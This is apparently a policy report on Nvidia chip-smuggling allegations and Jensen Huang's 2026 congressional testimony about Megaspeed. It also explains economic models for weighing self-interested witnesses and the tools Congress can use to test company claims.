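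He describes these cases, several of them from Bloomberg's reporting:

| Case | Allegation | Status or response |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, a server maker | A co-founder and two other men smuggled servers worth billions of dollars to China | US prosecutors charged them in March 2026 |
| Aperia, an early Nvidia cloud partner in Singapore | Its chief executive ran a smuggling operation | He has pleaded not guilty |
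| Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi | It rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, according to Chinese financing filings | Moonshot disputes the filings |
| Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore | Some of its Nvidia chips ended up in China | Megaspeed denies smuggling |

Within a week of the Super Micro charges, Warren and Senator Jim Banks asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate whether Huang's earlier remark about smuggling had misled officials who were deciding on Nvidia's export licenses, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). Huang had changed his tone by the time he arrived in Taiwan for the 2026 Computex trade show. Techstrong.it reported that he publicly urged Super Micro to tighten its export compliance.

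### Megaspeed

Megaspeed bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally legal at the time, so Chinese companies' use of Megaspeed's chips doesn't prove diversion. The dispute is over whether some of the chips themselves went to China.

According to Grunewald, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 through November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, at the US government's request, it found about 86,000. The other 50,000 would have been worth about $1.7 billion at the average price. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

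Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Huang went further on October 29, 2026, saying "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one", according to *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026). GPUs (graphics processing units) are the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. The difference between the two claims matters because even 1% of 136,000 chips is 1,360 chips.

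Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contradicted the stronger version under oath. Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026) reports that he told House members on December 2 that Nvidia's team had not physically verified every GPU at Megaspeed and could not rule out small-scale or later diversion. Huang may have been counting chips that Nvidia had traced through records, but someone who hears that a company counted every chip will assume that its staff saw them. Even a perfect count can't show where the chips went afterward.

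Grunewald also cites a larger allegation. Two people who know Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive (no relation to Jensen Huang), told The Information that she helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments through Chinese companies. Those companies reportedly moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. The allegation relies on unnamed sources, and it isn't clear how much the shipments overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

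Jensen Huang had a conflict of interest when he defended Megaspeed. In the October interview, he called his interactions with Alice Huang "completely normal", but he later admitted to an affair with her. US officials reportedly suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. He says he did not believe she worked for Chinese intelligence and never gave her confidential information.

The conflict may have affected Nvidia's dealings with the government. In 2025, Teter asked Commerce Department export enforcement officials about their Megaspeed investigation. He had learned that Jensen Huang and other executives had met with Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer about a separate investigation in Singapore. House members asked Teter whether Jensen Huang wanted him to approach the government as a favor to Alice Huang. Teter replied that one "must consider the possibility", according to the House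 Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026).

### What Huang told Congress

House members questioned Huang under oath on December 1, 2026. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them. When members asked several times whether he stood by his 2025 statement, he didn't answer directly and pointed to Nvidia's compliance procedures.

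He also said he could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how it had vetted the company or why it had stopped selling to it. A busy chief executive may well forget such details, but five weeks earlier Huang had spoken confidently about the count of Megaspeed's chips. The committee counted 138 uses of "I do not recall", though the number means little for an interview that lasted more than 11 hours.

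On December 3, Huang testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee. Its chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether Megaspeed or anyone else was smuggling chips. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," Huang replied, according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). He said that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell finished machines to data centers and cloud companies, and that leaks happen along the way. In his opening statement, he had said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them or would do so.

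Warren accused Huang of lying about smuggling when it was already front-page news. She said he had lied about having counted all of Megaspeed's chips, "unless he counted with his eyes closed", and that some had reportedly turned up in a data center project in Shanghai. She also accused him of lying when he said there was no need to worry about China's military getting Nvidia's chips. Huang defended himself by saying he had argued only that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology.

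On diversion, Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, quotes his reply: "It was not a lie." Huang continued, "It is my belief that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China." That doesn't answer the charge about his 2025 statement, which covered all of Nvidia's chips. Megaspeed could be entirely innocent and the statement would still be false. Huang's statements over those 19 months make separate claims that need different evidence:

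| Claim | What would disprove it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| There is no evidence of any diversion | One documented case | The Hsu case disproves it, and Huang now says smuggling happens |
| Megaspeed did not divert chips | Megaspeed's chips turning up in China | Nvidia's audit and the reports from Shanghai raise doubts, but there is no public proof |
| Nvidia did not knowingly sell to smugglers | Messages or internal reports showing that staff knew | No public proof that they knew |

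The last claim is the hardest to test because it concerns what people inside Nvidia believed. The committee says that Huang routinely deletes his messages, which could remove evidence for or against the claim. A company can also remain ignorant by not checking. Teter testified that neither Megaspeed's ownership structure nor its lack of revenue raised red flags when Nvidia took it on as a customer, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026). When House members asked about 50 missing Blackwell chips, he said he did not know whether Nvidia would have treated them as a sign of possible diversion.

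Nvidia's denial of wrongdoing has some support. On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Investigators had been looking into Megaspeed, so this assessment is stronger evidence than a company's statement that it has seen nothing. But the official's statement was about Huang and Nvidia, so it doesn't clear Megaspeed. President Trump had also publicly supported Huang, which is a reason to wait for the investigation to finish.

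### Where Huang and his lawyer disagree

Nvidia eventually put Megaspeed on its internal list of companies it would not sell to. Huang told House members on December 1 that he had learned of this "quite a bit later". The next day, Teter said he had told Huang "right away" and that Huang had accepted the decision. *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Representative Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the two accounts "absolutely" conflicted.

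One of them may have misremembered. But if Teter is right, when Huang called Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed normal in October 2026, he had known for about a year that Nvidia had cut the company off.

Huang and Teter also disagree about who was responsible for export compliance. Huang testified that the general counsel had "ultimate control" of it. Teter called it a companywide effort but acknowledged that the compliance department reported to his legal team.

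Even the date of the block is in dispute. The Justice and Commerce departments have said that Nvidia blocked Megaspeed in June 2025. Teter said that he ordered the block in October 2025, after Megaspeed kept Nvidia's staff from opening crates at its Malaysian facilities, and that Nvidia had never told the government it happened in June. The date matters because the *New York Times* published an investigation of Megaspeed on October 9, so a block in October, unlike one in June, may have been a response to the article.

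In Nvidia's favor, it blocked Megaspeed even though Megaspeed was not on a government blacklist. But Teter testified that Nvidia does not automatically tell computer makers when it blocks a company, so a blocked company might still get Nvidia chips from one of them. He also confirmed that Nvidia can see who the computer makers' customers are, which weakens Huang's point about the complicated supply chain. Huang has a stronger case when he says that Nvidia struggles to identify the people who rent computing power from those customers.

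Committee chairmen who want stronger export controls chose most of the published excerpts, so the excerpts probably show Nvidia at its worst. The committees have released both transcripts, so Nvidia's defenders can look for passages the chairmen left out.

### What remains under investigation

US authorities are still investigating whether Megaspeed illegally shipped chips to China. Nvidia told senators that it was still looking into companies linked to Megaspeed, some of which it had learned about only from recent press reports. The House chairmen have called for further investigation. The Senate Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17. Some senators also want to question Nvidia's board.

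Senator Richard Blumenthal is pursuing a separate matter, Nvidia's $25 million in contributions to President Trump's White House ballroom. Five weeks after the second payment, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Blumenthal says the timing suggests "a pay-to-play scheme", but timing alone can't show that the payment influenced the decision.

### Was Huawei a close rival?

Huang told reporters in Washington in April 2025 that Huawei was "one of the most formidable technology companies in the world". At Computex the next month, he predicted that Chinese researchers who could not buy American chips would use domestic ones. "They will use the second-best," he said, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang criticizes US curbs on AI chip sales* (2025).

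"Formidable" is too vague to test, but the prediction was largely right about the Chinese market. Huang said export controls had cut Nvidia's market share in China from 95% to 50%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure*. Chan's figures for the House committee show a similar decline.

Huawei's output looks much weaker, at only about 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. Huang was right if he meant that Huawei was winning customers in China, but independent estimates don't support him if he meant that Huawei could soon make up for the loss of Nvidia's chips.

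The behavior of Chinese buyers also supports Feith's point that Chinese firms lack good substitutes for Nvidia's chips. According to the House committee's account of Teter's interview, the Commerce Department gave Nvidia its draft security conditions for H200 sales in early 2026, and Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese companies, which proposed changes. Companies content with Huawei's chips would have had little reason to negotiate over Nvidia's. Huang's admission that smuggling occurs supports Feith's point too.

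### Had the controls failed?

"I think, all in all, the export control was a failure," Huang told reporters at the same trade show, as Fortune (2025) reported. Whether he was right depends on the controls' purpose. They reduced Nvidia's market share, but officials imposed them to keep advanced computing power from China, and Chinese labs are short of it.

Smuggling would have been better evidence against the export controls than Nvidia's lost market share, because it would have shown that restricted chips were still reaching China. Huang had denied that smuggling was happening only days earlier. Admitting it would have supported his claim that the controls were failing, but would also have given Congress a reason to enforce them more strictly, which Nvidia did not want.

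## How much should a listener discount an interested witness?

A company's statement is evidence only to the extent that the company would have been less likely to make it if it were false. Jensen Huang had reason to deny chip diversion whether or not it was happening, so his denial in May 2025 should have moved listeners only a little. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, puts numbers on this:

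odds after = odds before × (chance of the statement if true ÷ chance of the statement if false)

The part in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, or odds of 1 to 1. If the claim serves the company's interest, the company might make it 95% of the time when it is true and 70% of the time when it is false. The ratio is then 1.36, so the listener's belief should rise to about 58%. If the claim hurts the company, the company might make it 60% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false. The ratio is then 6, so belief should rise to about 86%.

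A company's silence is also evidence. With the same numbers, the company would stay silent 5% of the time if the self-serving claim were true and 30% of the time if it were false. A listener who expected the claim and didn't hear it should lower their belief in it from 50% to about 14%, a much bigger change than hearing it would have caused.

Nobody knows these percentages for a real company, but a legislator can consider what the company would have said if the facts had been different. Anthropic has argued for export controls both when Chinese labs were slow and when they kept up. Nvidia could argue for selling to China if Huawei were strong, because a ban would be pointless, or if Huawei were weak, because American chips could still become the standard there. A recommendation that a company would make either way has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The facts the company offers in support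 may still be informative.

Statements against interest also need scrutiny. Huang told senators in December 2026 that he believed smuggling happened, but a smuggler had pleaded guilty a year earlier. Denying it again would have hurt him more than admitting it, so the admission is weak evidence of his candor.

### When nobody can check the statement

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a biased expert can convey this way. In their best-known example, the expert knows a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants to pick a number equal to that value, and the expert wants the listener to pick a number higher by b, the bias. Each of them loses the square of the gap between the number picked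 and the number they wanted.

The expert can't credibly report an exact number. If the listener believed every number, the expert would add b. If the listener responded by subtracting b, the expert would add 2b, and so on without end. The expert can only convey which of several ranges the truth lies in, and the ranges have to be set so that the expert never gains by naming the wrong range.

Suppose the American lead could be anything from 0 to 24 months, and a witness with a bias of 0.2, perhaps a developer talking to investors, wants it to look 4.8 months longer than it is. The witness might try to say "short" for anything under 12 months and "long" for anything over. The listener would take "short" to mean about 6 months and "long" about 18, the middle of each range. But a witness who knew the lead was 10 months would want the listener to believe 14.8, which is closer to 18 than to 6, and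 so would say "long".

The only workable cutoff between "short" and "long" is 2.4 months. A listener who hears "short" then estimates a lead of about 1.2 months, and one who hears "long" estimates about 13.2. If the true lead is exactly 2.4 months, the witness wants the listener to believe 7.2, which is 6 months from either estimate, so the witness gains nothing by switching answers. "Long" covers nine-tenths of the possibilities, so hearing the witness reduces the listener's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) only from 6.9 months to 5.9.

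In general, N different messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

The reason is that each range has to be longer than the one below it by 4b. The shortest range has length (1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N, a formula that *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses in a benchmark of language models' honesty. If there are too many messages, that length falls to zero or below. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives the thresholds for two, three and four messages as biases of 1/4, 1/12 and 1/24. On a scale of 24 months, they work out as follows:

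| Witness's bias | Most messages possible |
|---|---|
| 6 months or more | 1, which conveys nothing |
| 2 months to just under 6 | 2 |
| 1 month to just under 2 | 3 |
| 0.6 months to just under 1 | 4 |

A listener can't rely on the precision of a claim from even a slightly biased witness. A witness with a bias of 1.2 months can credibly convey at most whether the lead is under 3.2 months, between 3.2 and 11.2, or over 11.2, so the witness's word alone can't establish that it is six months rather than eight.

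American companies testifying before Congress usually gain by making the lead look short, so the example reverses. For a witness who wants the lead to look 4.8 months shorter, the cut between "short" and "long" is at 21.6 months. Hearing "short" moves the listener's best guess only from 12 months to 10.8, while hearing "long" moves it to 22.8. As with Bayes' rule, the listener learns more from the message that goes against the witness's interest.

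Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but they confirmed the theorem and supplied a correct proof. A bigger problem is that the model assumes the listener knows the witness's bias, the witness speaks once, and nobody punishes a lie. Real companies testify repeatedly and can be punished for lying, so their statements may convey more than the model allows. Within the model, the result is also an upper limit, because if the listener ignores the witness and the witness therefore says nothing useful, neither has a reason to change.

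### When the listener can check the evidence

A company that hands over test results can hide a bad result but can't easily fake a good one. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) models a salesman who can report or conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the salesman discloses everything relevant.

Suppose a developer has measured the American lead, the result is equally likely to be 3, 6, 9 or 12 months, and the developer wants the lead to look short. If it found 3 months, it publishes. Listeners would then take silence to mean 6, 9 or 12 months, an average of 9, so a developer that found 6 publishes too. Silence then leaves only 9 or 12, an average of 10.5, so a developer that found 9 also publishes. Only a developer that found 12 has nothing to gain by publishing, so a listener who hears nothing should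 assume 12.

This argument needs several conditions, and each can fail in a hearing:

- **The listener knows the company has the evidence.** If there is an even chance that the developer never measured the lead, it publishes only 3 or 6. Silence then means 8.5 months on average, and results of 9 and 12 stay hidden. When Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra gave senators no lead in months in December 2025, they couldn't tell whether the company had a recent figure.
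- **Disclosure is free.** Publishing may reveal trade secrets. If this costs the developer as much as making the lead look two months longer, a developer that found 9 months can do better by staying silent. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for redacting METR's evidence, so a reader can't assume that the redacted parts were unfavorable.
- **The listener knows which way the company leans and is suspicious enough.** Someone who simply ignores missing results will be misled by the ones the company picked.
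- **The listener has time for all of it.** Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only some of the facts. In that version, the salesman can report just the most favorable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one reported.

The last condition fails whenever a company presents a few charts in a five-minute statement. Suppose a developer has run 20 tests, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and shows the best five. Those five will average about 86, while all 20 average 50. A listener who knows there were 20 tests can correct for this, because the lowest of the five will be about 76, so the other 15 should lie between 0 and 76 and average about 38, which brings the overall average back to 50. A listener who thinks there were only five tests will overestimate the average by 36 points. So it helps to ask a company how many tests it ran, even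 if it won't release the other results.

### When two interested witnesses testify

Committees often invite witnesses from opposing sides, hoping the truth will come out. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) extends the cheap-talk model to two experts who both know the truth and speak in turn, each aware of the other.

If both experts lean the same way, hearing the second one never helps. One of their examples has biases of 1/40 and 1/9, which on the 24-month scale are 0.6 and 2.7 months. Converted to months, the listener's typical errors are:

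| Witnesses heard | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Less biased witness alone | 2.2 months |
| More biased witness alone | 4.4 months |
| Both, when both influence the listener | 3.8 months |

A listener would do better to ignore the more biased witness, who makes the less biased one less useful. The vaguest message covers leads of 14.4 to 24 months when the less biased witness speaks alone, but 8.2 to 24 months when both witnesses influence the listener.

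Witnesses who lean in opposite directions can help a great deal. Suppose the first wants the lead to look shorter, the second wants it to look 4.8 months longer, and the true lead is 10 months. The listener accepts the first witness's number unless the second objects with a number at least 9.6 months higher:

1. If the first witness says 10, the second would have to say at least 19.6. The second wants the listener to believe 14.8, and 19.6 is exactly as far from that as 10 is, so objecting gains nothing.
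2. If the first witness says 9, the second can object with 18.6. That is 3.8 months from 14.8, while 9 is 5.8 months away, so the second objects.
3. The first witness, who wanted a low number, ends up with 18.6. Telling the truth would have been better.

This works for any lead under 14.4 months. Above that, the second witness's objection would have to exceed 24 months, so the listener learns only that the lead is between 14.4 and 24. The listener's typical error is about 1.8 months, compared with 5.9 for one witness with the same bias. The journal version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that letting opposed experts rebut each other can reveal the whole truth.

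Hearing two witnesses with opposite biases stops helping when both are extremists, which in this example means each has a bias of 12 months or more. Such witnesses want the listener to believe the most extreme answer whatever the truth is, and the listener learns nothing from hearing both.

Nvidia and Anthropic both gain from saying that China is close, so a committee learns little when the second agrees with the first. They are opposed on whether the export controls work and on how much smuggling occurs, but they may be close to extremists on those questions. The model also assumes that both experts know the truth, and neither company knows how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls.

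Opposed witnesses are more useful when the committee can check their evidence. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when competition between such parties brings out all the relevant information. A sophisticated, well-informed listener may not need competition, because they can suspect that anything a witness withholds is unfavorable to that witness. Competition alone generally isn't enough for an unsophisticated listener, who can still do well if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. On smuggling, for example, a document that embarrasses Nvidia helps Anthropic's case, so Anthropic has a reason to produce it. But a test showing that China is far behind helps neither company's case, and both might leave it out.

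More witnesses can even make things worse. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found that when parties lose something by disclosing information, each may reveal less because others are also informing the listener. A party has less reason to give up a trade secret if the listener will probably learn the truth anyway. The effect reverses when parties lose something by hiding or faking information, and each reveals more.

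Economists don't all favor consulting experts with opposite biases. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* models a decision maker who delegates to experts. In this model, a second expert can help even if they are as biased as the first or more so, and equal biases are better than opposite ones. Results like these depend on the rules of the exchange, so a committee needs to consider how its hearing will run before using them to choose witnesses.

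### How large the bias is in drug research

These models use invented biases, but medical researchers have measured a real one. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, has compared drug and device studies that manufacturers paid for with studies that had other funding. Its 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined results from 75 papers. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 out of 100 independent studies reported that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 industry-funded ones would.

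The usual quality checks didn't explain the difference. Industry-funded studies did about as well as others on most of them and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who got which treatment. Companies may instead have chosen weaker comparison treatments or published selectively. The reviewers also found that industry-funded studies' conclusions matched their results less often than other studies' did. Readers of company testimony, like readers of those studies, can guard against this by looking at the numbers before the summary.

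The 1.27 combines results for products that work and products that don't, so it isn't a likelihood ratio. Suppose half of all products work, and independent studies favor 80% of the products that work and 20% of those that don't. A favorable independent study then raises the probability that a product works from 50% to 80%. If all the extra favorable results from industry are for products that don't work, industry-funded studies favor 47% of those products, and a favorable one raises the probability only to 63%. If the extra favorable results instead come from companies testing products that are more likely to work, the discount should be smaller.

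The 1.27 figure does not carry over directly to AI companies. Drug trials usually follow a written plan and measure outcomes in a standard way, while a witness in a hearing can choose the question, the comparison and the wording. This leaves more room for bias, but no one seems to have measured how much more.

### Why an interest does not refute a claim

Discounting a self-serving claim means moving less toward it, not moving away from it. If a company is even slightly more likely to make a claim when it is true than when it is false, hearing the claim should raise the listener's belief in it or leave that belief about where it was. A senator who becomes more confident that China is far behind because Nvidia said China was close has made a mistake, unless Nvidia is more likely to say that when it is false.

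An interested expert can be more useful than a neutral person who knows little. Suppose a neutral commentator makes a claim 55% of the time when it is true and 45% of the time when it is false. Hearing the claim from that person raises a listener's confidence in it from 50% to 55%. Hearing it from a company that makes the claim 95% of the time when it is true and 70% of the time when it is false raises it to 58%. Excluding everyone with a stake would remove most of the people who have tested the models or sold the chips.

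Bias also matters less once others can repeat the work. DeepSeek's R1 is an open-weight model, so outsiders can run their own tests of how it compares with American models. A listener has to take Jack Clark's word on that comparison only for what outsiders can't check, such as the results of Anthropic's private tests.

### Track records

A company's record of past statements can replace some of the guesswork about its motives. The likelihood ratio for a kind of claim is how often the company made it when it turned out to be true, divided by how often the company made it when it turned out to be false. Suppose a company had 40 opportunities to predict that Chinese labs would match a given American model within six months. The labs matched the model in 20 cases, and the company had predicted a match in 18 of those. The labs fell short in the other 20, and the company had predicted a match in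 six of those. The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 30%, or 3, so the company's next prediction of a match should move a listener who thought one 50% likely to 75%.

The share of a company's claims that proved right isn't enough to decide how much to discount its testimony. A company that always says "China is close" will be right for as long as China is close, but its statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 because it would say the same thing if China fell behind.

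Forecasts with probabilities are easier to score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so a witness who doesn't average below 0.25 over many forecasts has shown no skill. A legislator could ask each company for the probability that a Chinese model will match Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index by June 30, 2027, and score the answers that July.

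Very few company statements so far are specific enough to build a track record from. Those that outsiders can check suggest keeping a separate record for each subject rather than giving a witness a single score for honesty. Clark was more reliable on Anthropic's own tests than on a figure from an interview, and Huang was more reliable on Chinese demand for domestic chips than on smuggling.

Short records are also weak evidence. A forecaster who is right only 55% of the time has a 5% chance of getting five forecasts in a row right, so among 20 such forecasters, we would expect one to do it. A company can also be accurate on small matters for years and then use that reputation to mislead legislators about a bill worth billions of dollars.

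Scoring witnesses' forecasts for accuracy can also change what they say. Krishna and Morgan describe research by Ottaviani and Sorensen on experts who care only about appearing correct. When such experts speak one after another, they may ignore what they know and repeat what others have said. A committee can reduce this problem by collecting the companies' forecasts separately and publishing them all at once.

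## What powers and procedures can test a company's claim?

A track record takes years to build, and Congress may have to vote within weeks. But a committee can put a witness under oath, ask for written answers and demand documents, and federal agencies can test models and inspect shipments. Most of these tools are more useful for exposing false statements about past events than for showing what export controls have caused.

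### The oath and false-statement law

A witness who knowingly lies to a committee under oath about something important commits perjury, which carries up to five years in prison. But many committees don't swear witnesses in at ordinary hearings. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to lie to the government even when not under oath. For Congress, though, it mainly covers authorized investigations and reviews, so it may not apply to an unsworn remark at a hearing on a bill.

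Under either law, prosecutors must prove that the witness knew the statement was false. An executive who sincerely believes that export controls have failed can say so without breaking either law, even if the evidence is weak. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a misleading answer isn't perjury if it is literally true, and that the questioner is responsible for following up.

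Testimony under oath works best with narrow questions about facts the witness knows. For example, Nvidia's general counsel admitted under oath that staff had not physically verified every Megaspeed chip, although Jensen Huang had claimed that all of them were counted.

### Disclosure forms and written questions

The House's "Truth in Testimony" rule requires witnesses from outside the government to disclose any federal grants and contracts, and any payments from foreign governments, that they received in the previous 36 months and that relate to the hearing. They must also disclose whether they are an officer, director or other fiduciary of an organization with an interest in the subject. The disclosure form doesn't cover how a bill would affect the company's profits. It also doesn't cover sales to private foreign customers, so a chipmaker could leave out its revenue from Alibaba.

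After a hearing, members can send questions for the record, which the witness answers in writing. The answers can include numbers that correct an impression from the hearing. Representative Haley Stevens, for example, wrote to Jack Clark of Anthropic that American models like Claude "consistently refuse" malicious requests about biological weapons. Clark replied with results from a test of 24 questions that experts had rated as concerning. DeepSeek's R1-0528 refused four of them, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12, only about half.

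Written answers are slow (Clark's came 11 weeks after the hearing), and lawyers can draft them to avoid the question. But they leave a record, which private conversations don't. Representative Bill Foster said that when he discussed chip tracking with Nvidia, its representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put anything in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's trade association had publicly called the same tracking requirements "potentially infeasible".

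Foster cosponsors the tracking bill, so he has a reason to report the conversation this way, and Nvidia did not comment. A committee could ask the company in writing whether it can meet the bill's requirements, by what date and at what cost. That would make it harder for Nvidia to tell lawmakers something different from what its association tells the public.

### Invitations, subpoenas and deleted messages

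An invited witness can decline to testify. In June 2026, Warren (2026) invited Huang to a Senate Banking Committee hearing a week later, where he would have had five minutes to speak before taking questions. Huang declined and instead offered committee members a visit to Nvidia's headquarters, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang won’t testify before the Senate on Nvidia’s China chip sales*. Warren is the committee's top Democrat, but Republicans control it, and a minority member generally can't issue a subpoena alone.

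Committee chairs have more leverage. In November, three Republican House chairmen asked Huang a second time to appear, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). ABC News' *House Republicans consider issuing subpoena to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that House Republicans were also considering a subpoena. Huang testified in both chambers in early December. By then he was at the center of a public scandal, so the threat of a subpoena may not be why he changed his mind.

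A subpoena legally requires a witness to appear or hand over documents. Defying one can be a crime, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. A civil suit to enforce a subpoena can take longer than the debate over a bill.

The Justice Department can also demand records for its own investigations. *DOJ serves Nvidia subpoenas related to alleged Chinese spy's data center company* (McGreevy, Gibson and Spunt, 2026) cited a source who said the department had subpoenaed Nvidia but that the company was not the target. Investigators usually keep such records secret until they bring charges, so lawmakers may have to vote without seeing them. By December 9, a federal indictment had alleged that Megaspeed helped divert AI technology to China, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors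 have yet to prove the allegation.

A House committee says Huang routinely deletes his messages, and a subpoena can't recover messages that no longer exist. A committee can send a company a letter asking it to preserve its records. The letter usually isn't binding in itself, but someone who destroys records after receiving it risks an obstruction charge. It makes sense to send one as soon as an inquiry begins.

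The hosts of security forums generally have none of these powers over a company's speaker. Clark, for instance, addressed the UN Security Council in 2023 as an invited guest. A legislator who hears a doubtful claim at such an event can send the company a written question about it later.

### Comparison with securities filings

A company that knowingly or recklessly misleads investors about something important can face lawsuits and action by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The standard is stricter for a registration statement such as Anthropic's S-1. Once a company sells shares under one, buyers can sue it over an important misstatement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. So if a company's statements to Congress conflict with its filings for investors, the filings are usually better evidence.

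Securities filings are most useful for checking claims about money. When Nvidia says the April 2025 H20 restriction hurt it, the $4.5 billion charge in its accounts supports the claim. Filings are less useful for checking claims about AI leads, because companies have little reason to tell investors how many months ahead of China they are.

### Government tests of models

CAISI can test an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation, which makes it a good check on claims about most Chinese models. Closed models are harder to test. Clark described Anthropic's August 2024 agreement with CAISI, which covers testing before and after release, as voluntary. Under a voluntary agreement, a company can decline to share an unreleased model or the private tests behind its testimony.

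Clark asked Congress to authorize CAISI permanently and give it more access to secure computing. He also acknowledged that Anthropic's national security expertise is limited compared with the government's. A committee could draw on the government's expertise by asking CAISI to rerun, in confidence, the tests a company has cited. The results would help establish how far ahead American models are, but not whether export controls are the reason.

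### Inspections

BIS, the export control agency, can visit a buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be, but such checks don't always happen even when the law requires them. From 1998, the law required the Commerce Department to check every high-performance computer above a certain speed that American companies exported to countries such as China and Russia. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found in *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* that the department had checked 104 of the 390 computers exported in fiscal 1998, or 27%, all with favorable results.

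Inspectors did not choose the 104 at random, because some governments, including China's, had refused to allow checks. If the choice had been random and exporters had lost track of ten of the 390, inspectors would have had only about a 4% chance of missing all ten. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) also pointed out that such visits confirmed where a computer was, but not how its owner used it.

BIS faces similar limits today. In 2025, it reportedly had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Clark supported a House proposal to fund the agency at $303 million, partly so it could enforce the chip rules. Nvidia's own inspectors can't compel access either, as they found at Megaspeed.

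Tips from insiders can show inspectors where to look. In May 2026, the Senate passed a bill to reward people who tell BIS about illegal exports (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). US authorities have also reportedly hidden tracking devices in some chip shipments (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. authorities allegedly placed secret tracking devices in AI chip shipments*).

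### How chip location checks work

A chip can help to prove where it is by answering a message quickly. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so:

maximum distance in kilometers = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

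Suppose the server is in Singapore. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometers and can't be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometers away. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in Hong Kong or near the server on a slow network. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make the signal go faster, so only a fast reply is strong evidence of where the chip is. The secret key stops another machine near the server from answering for the chip, unless someone copies the key.

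Like the visits in the 1990s, these checks can't show who is using a chip. A chip in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company were renting it. A chip that is switched off doesn't respond. Huang told senators that computers often sit in boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). So a missing response is a reason to send an inspector, but it doesn't prove smuggling.

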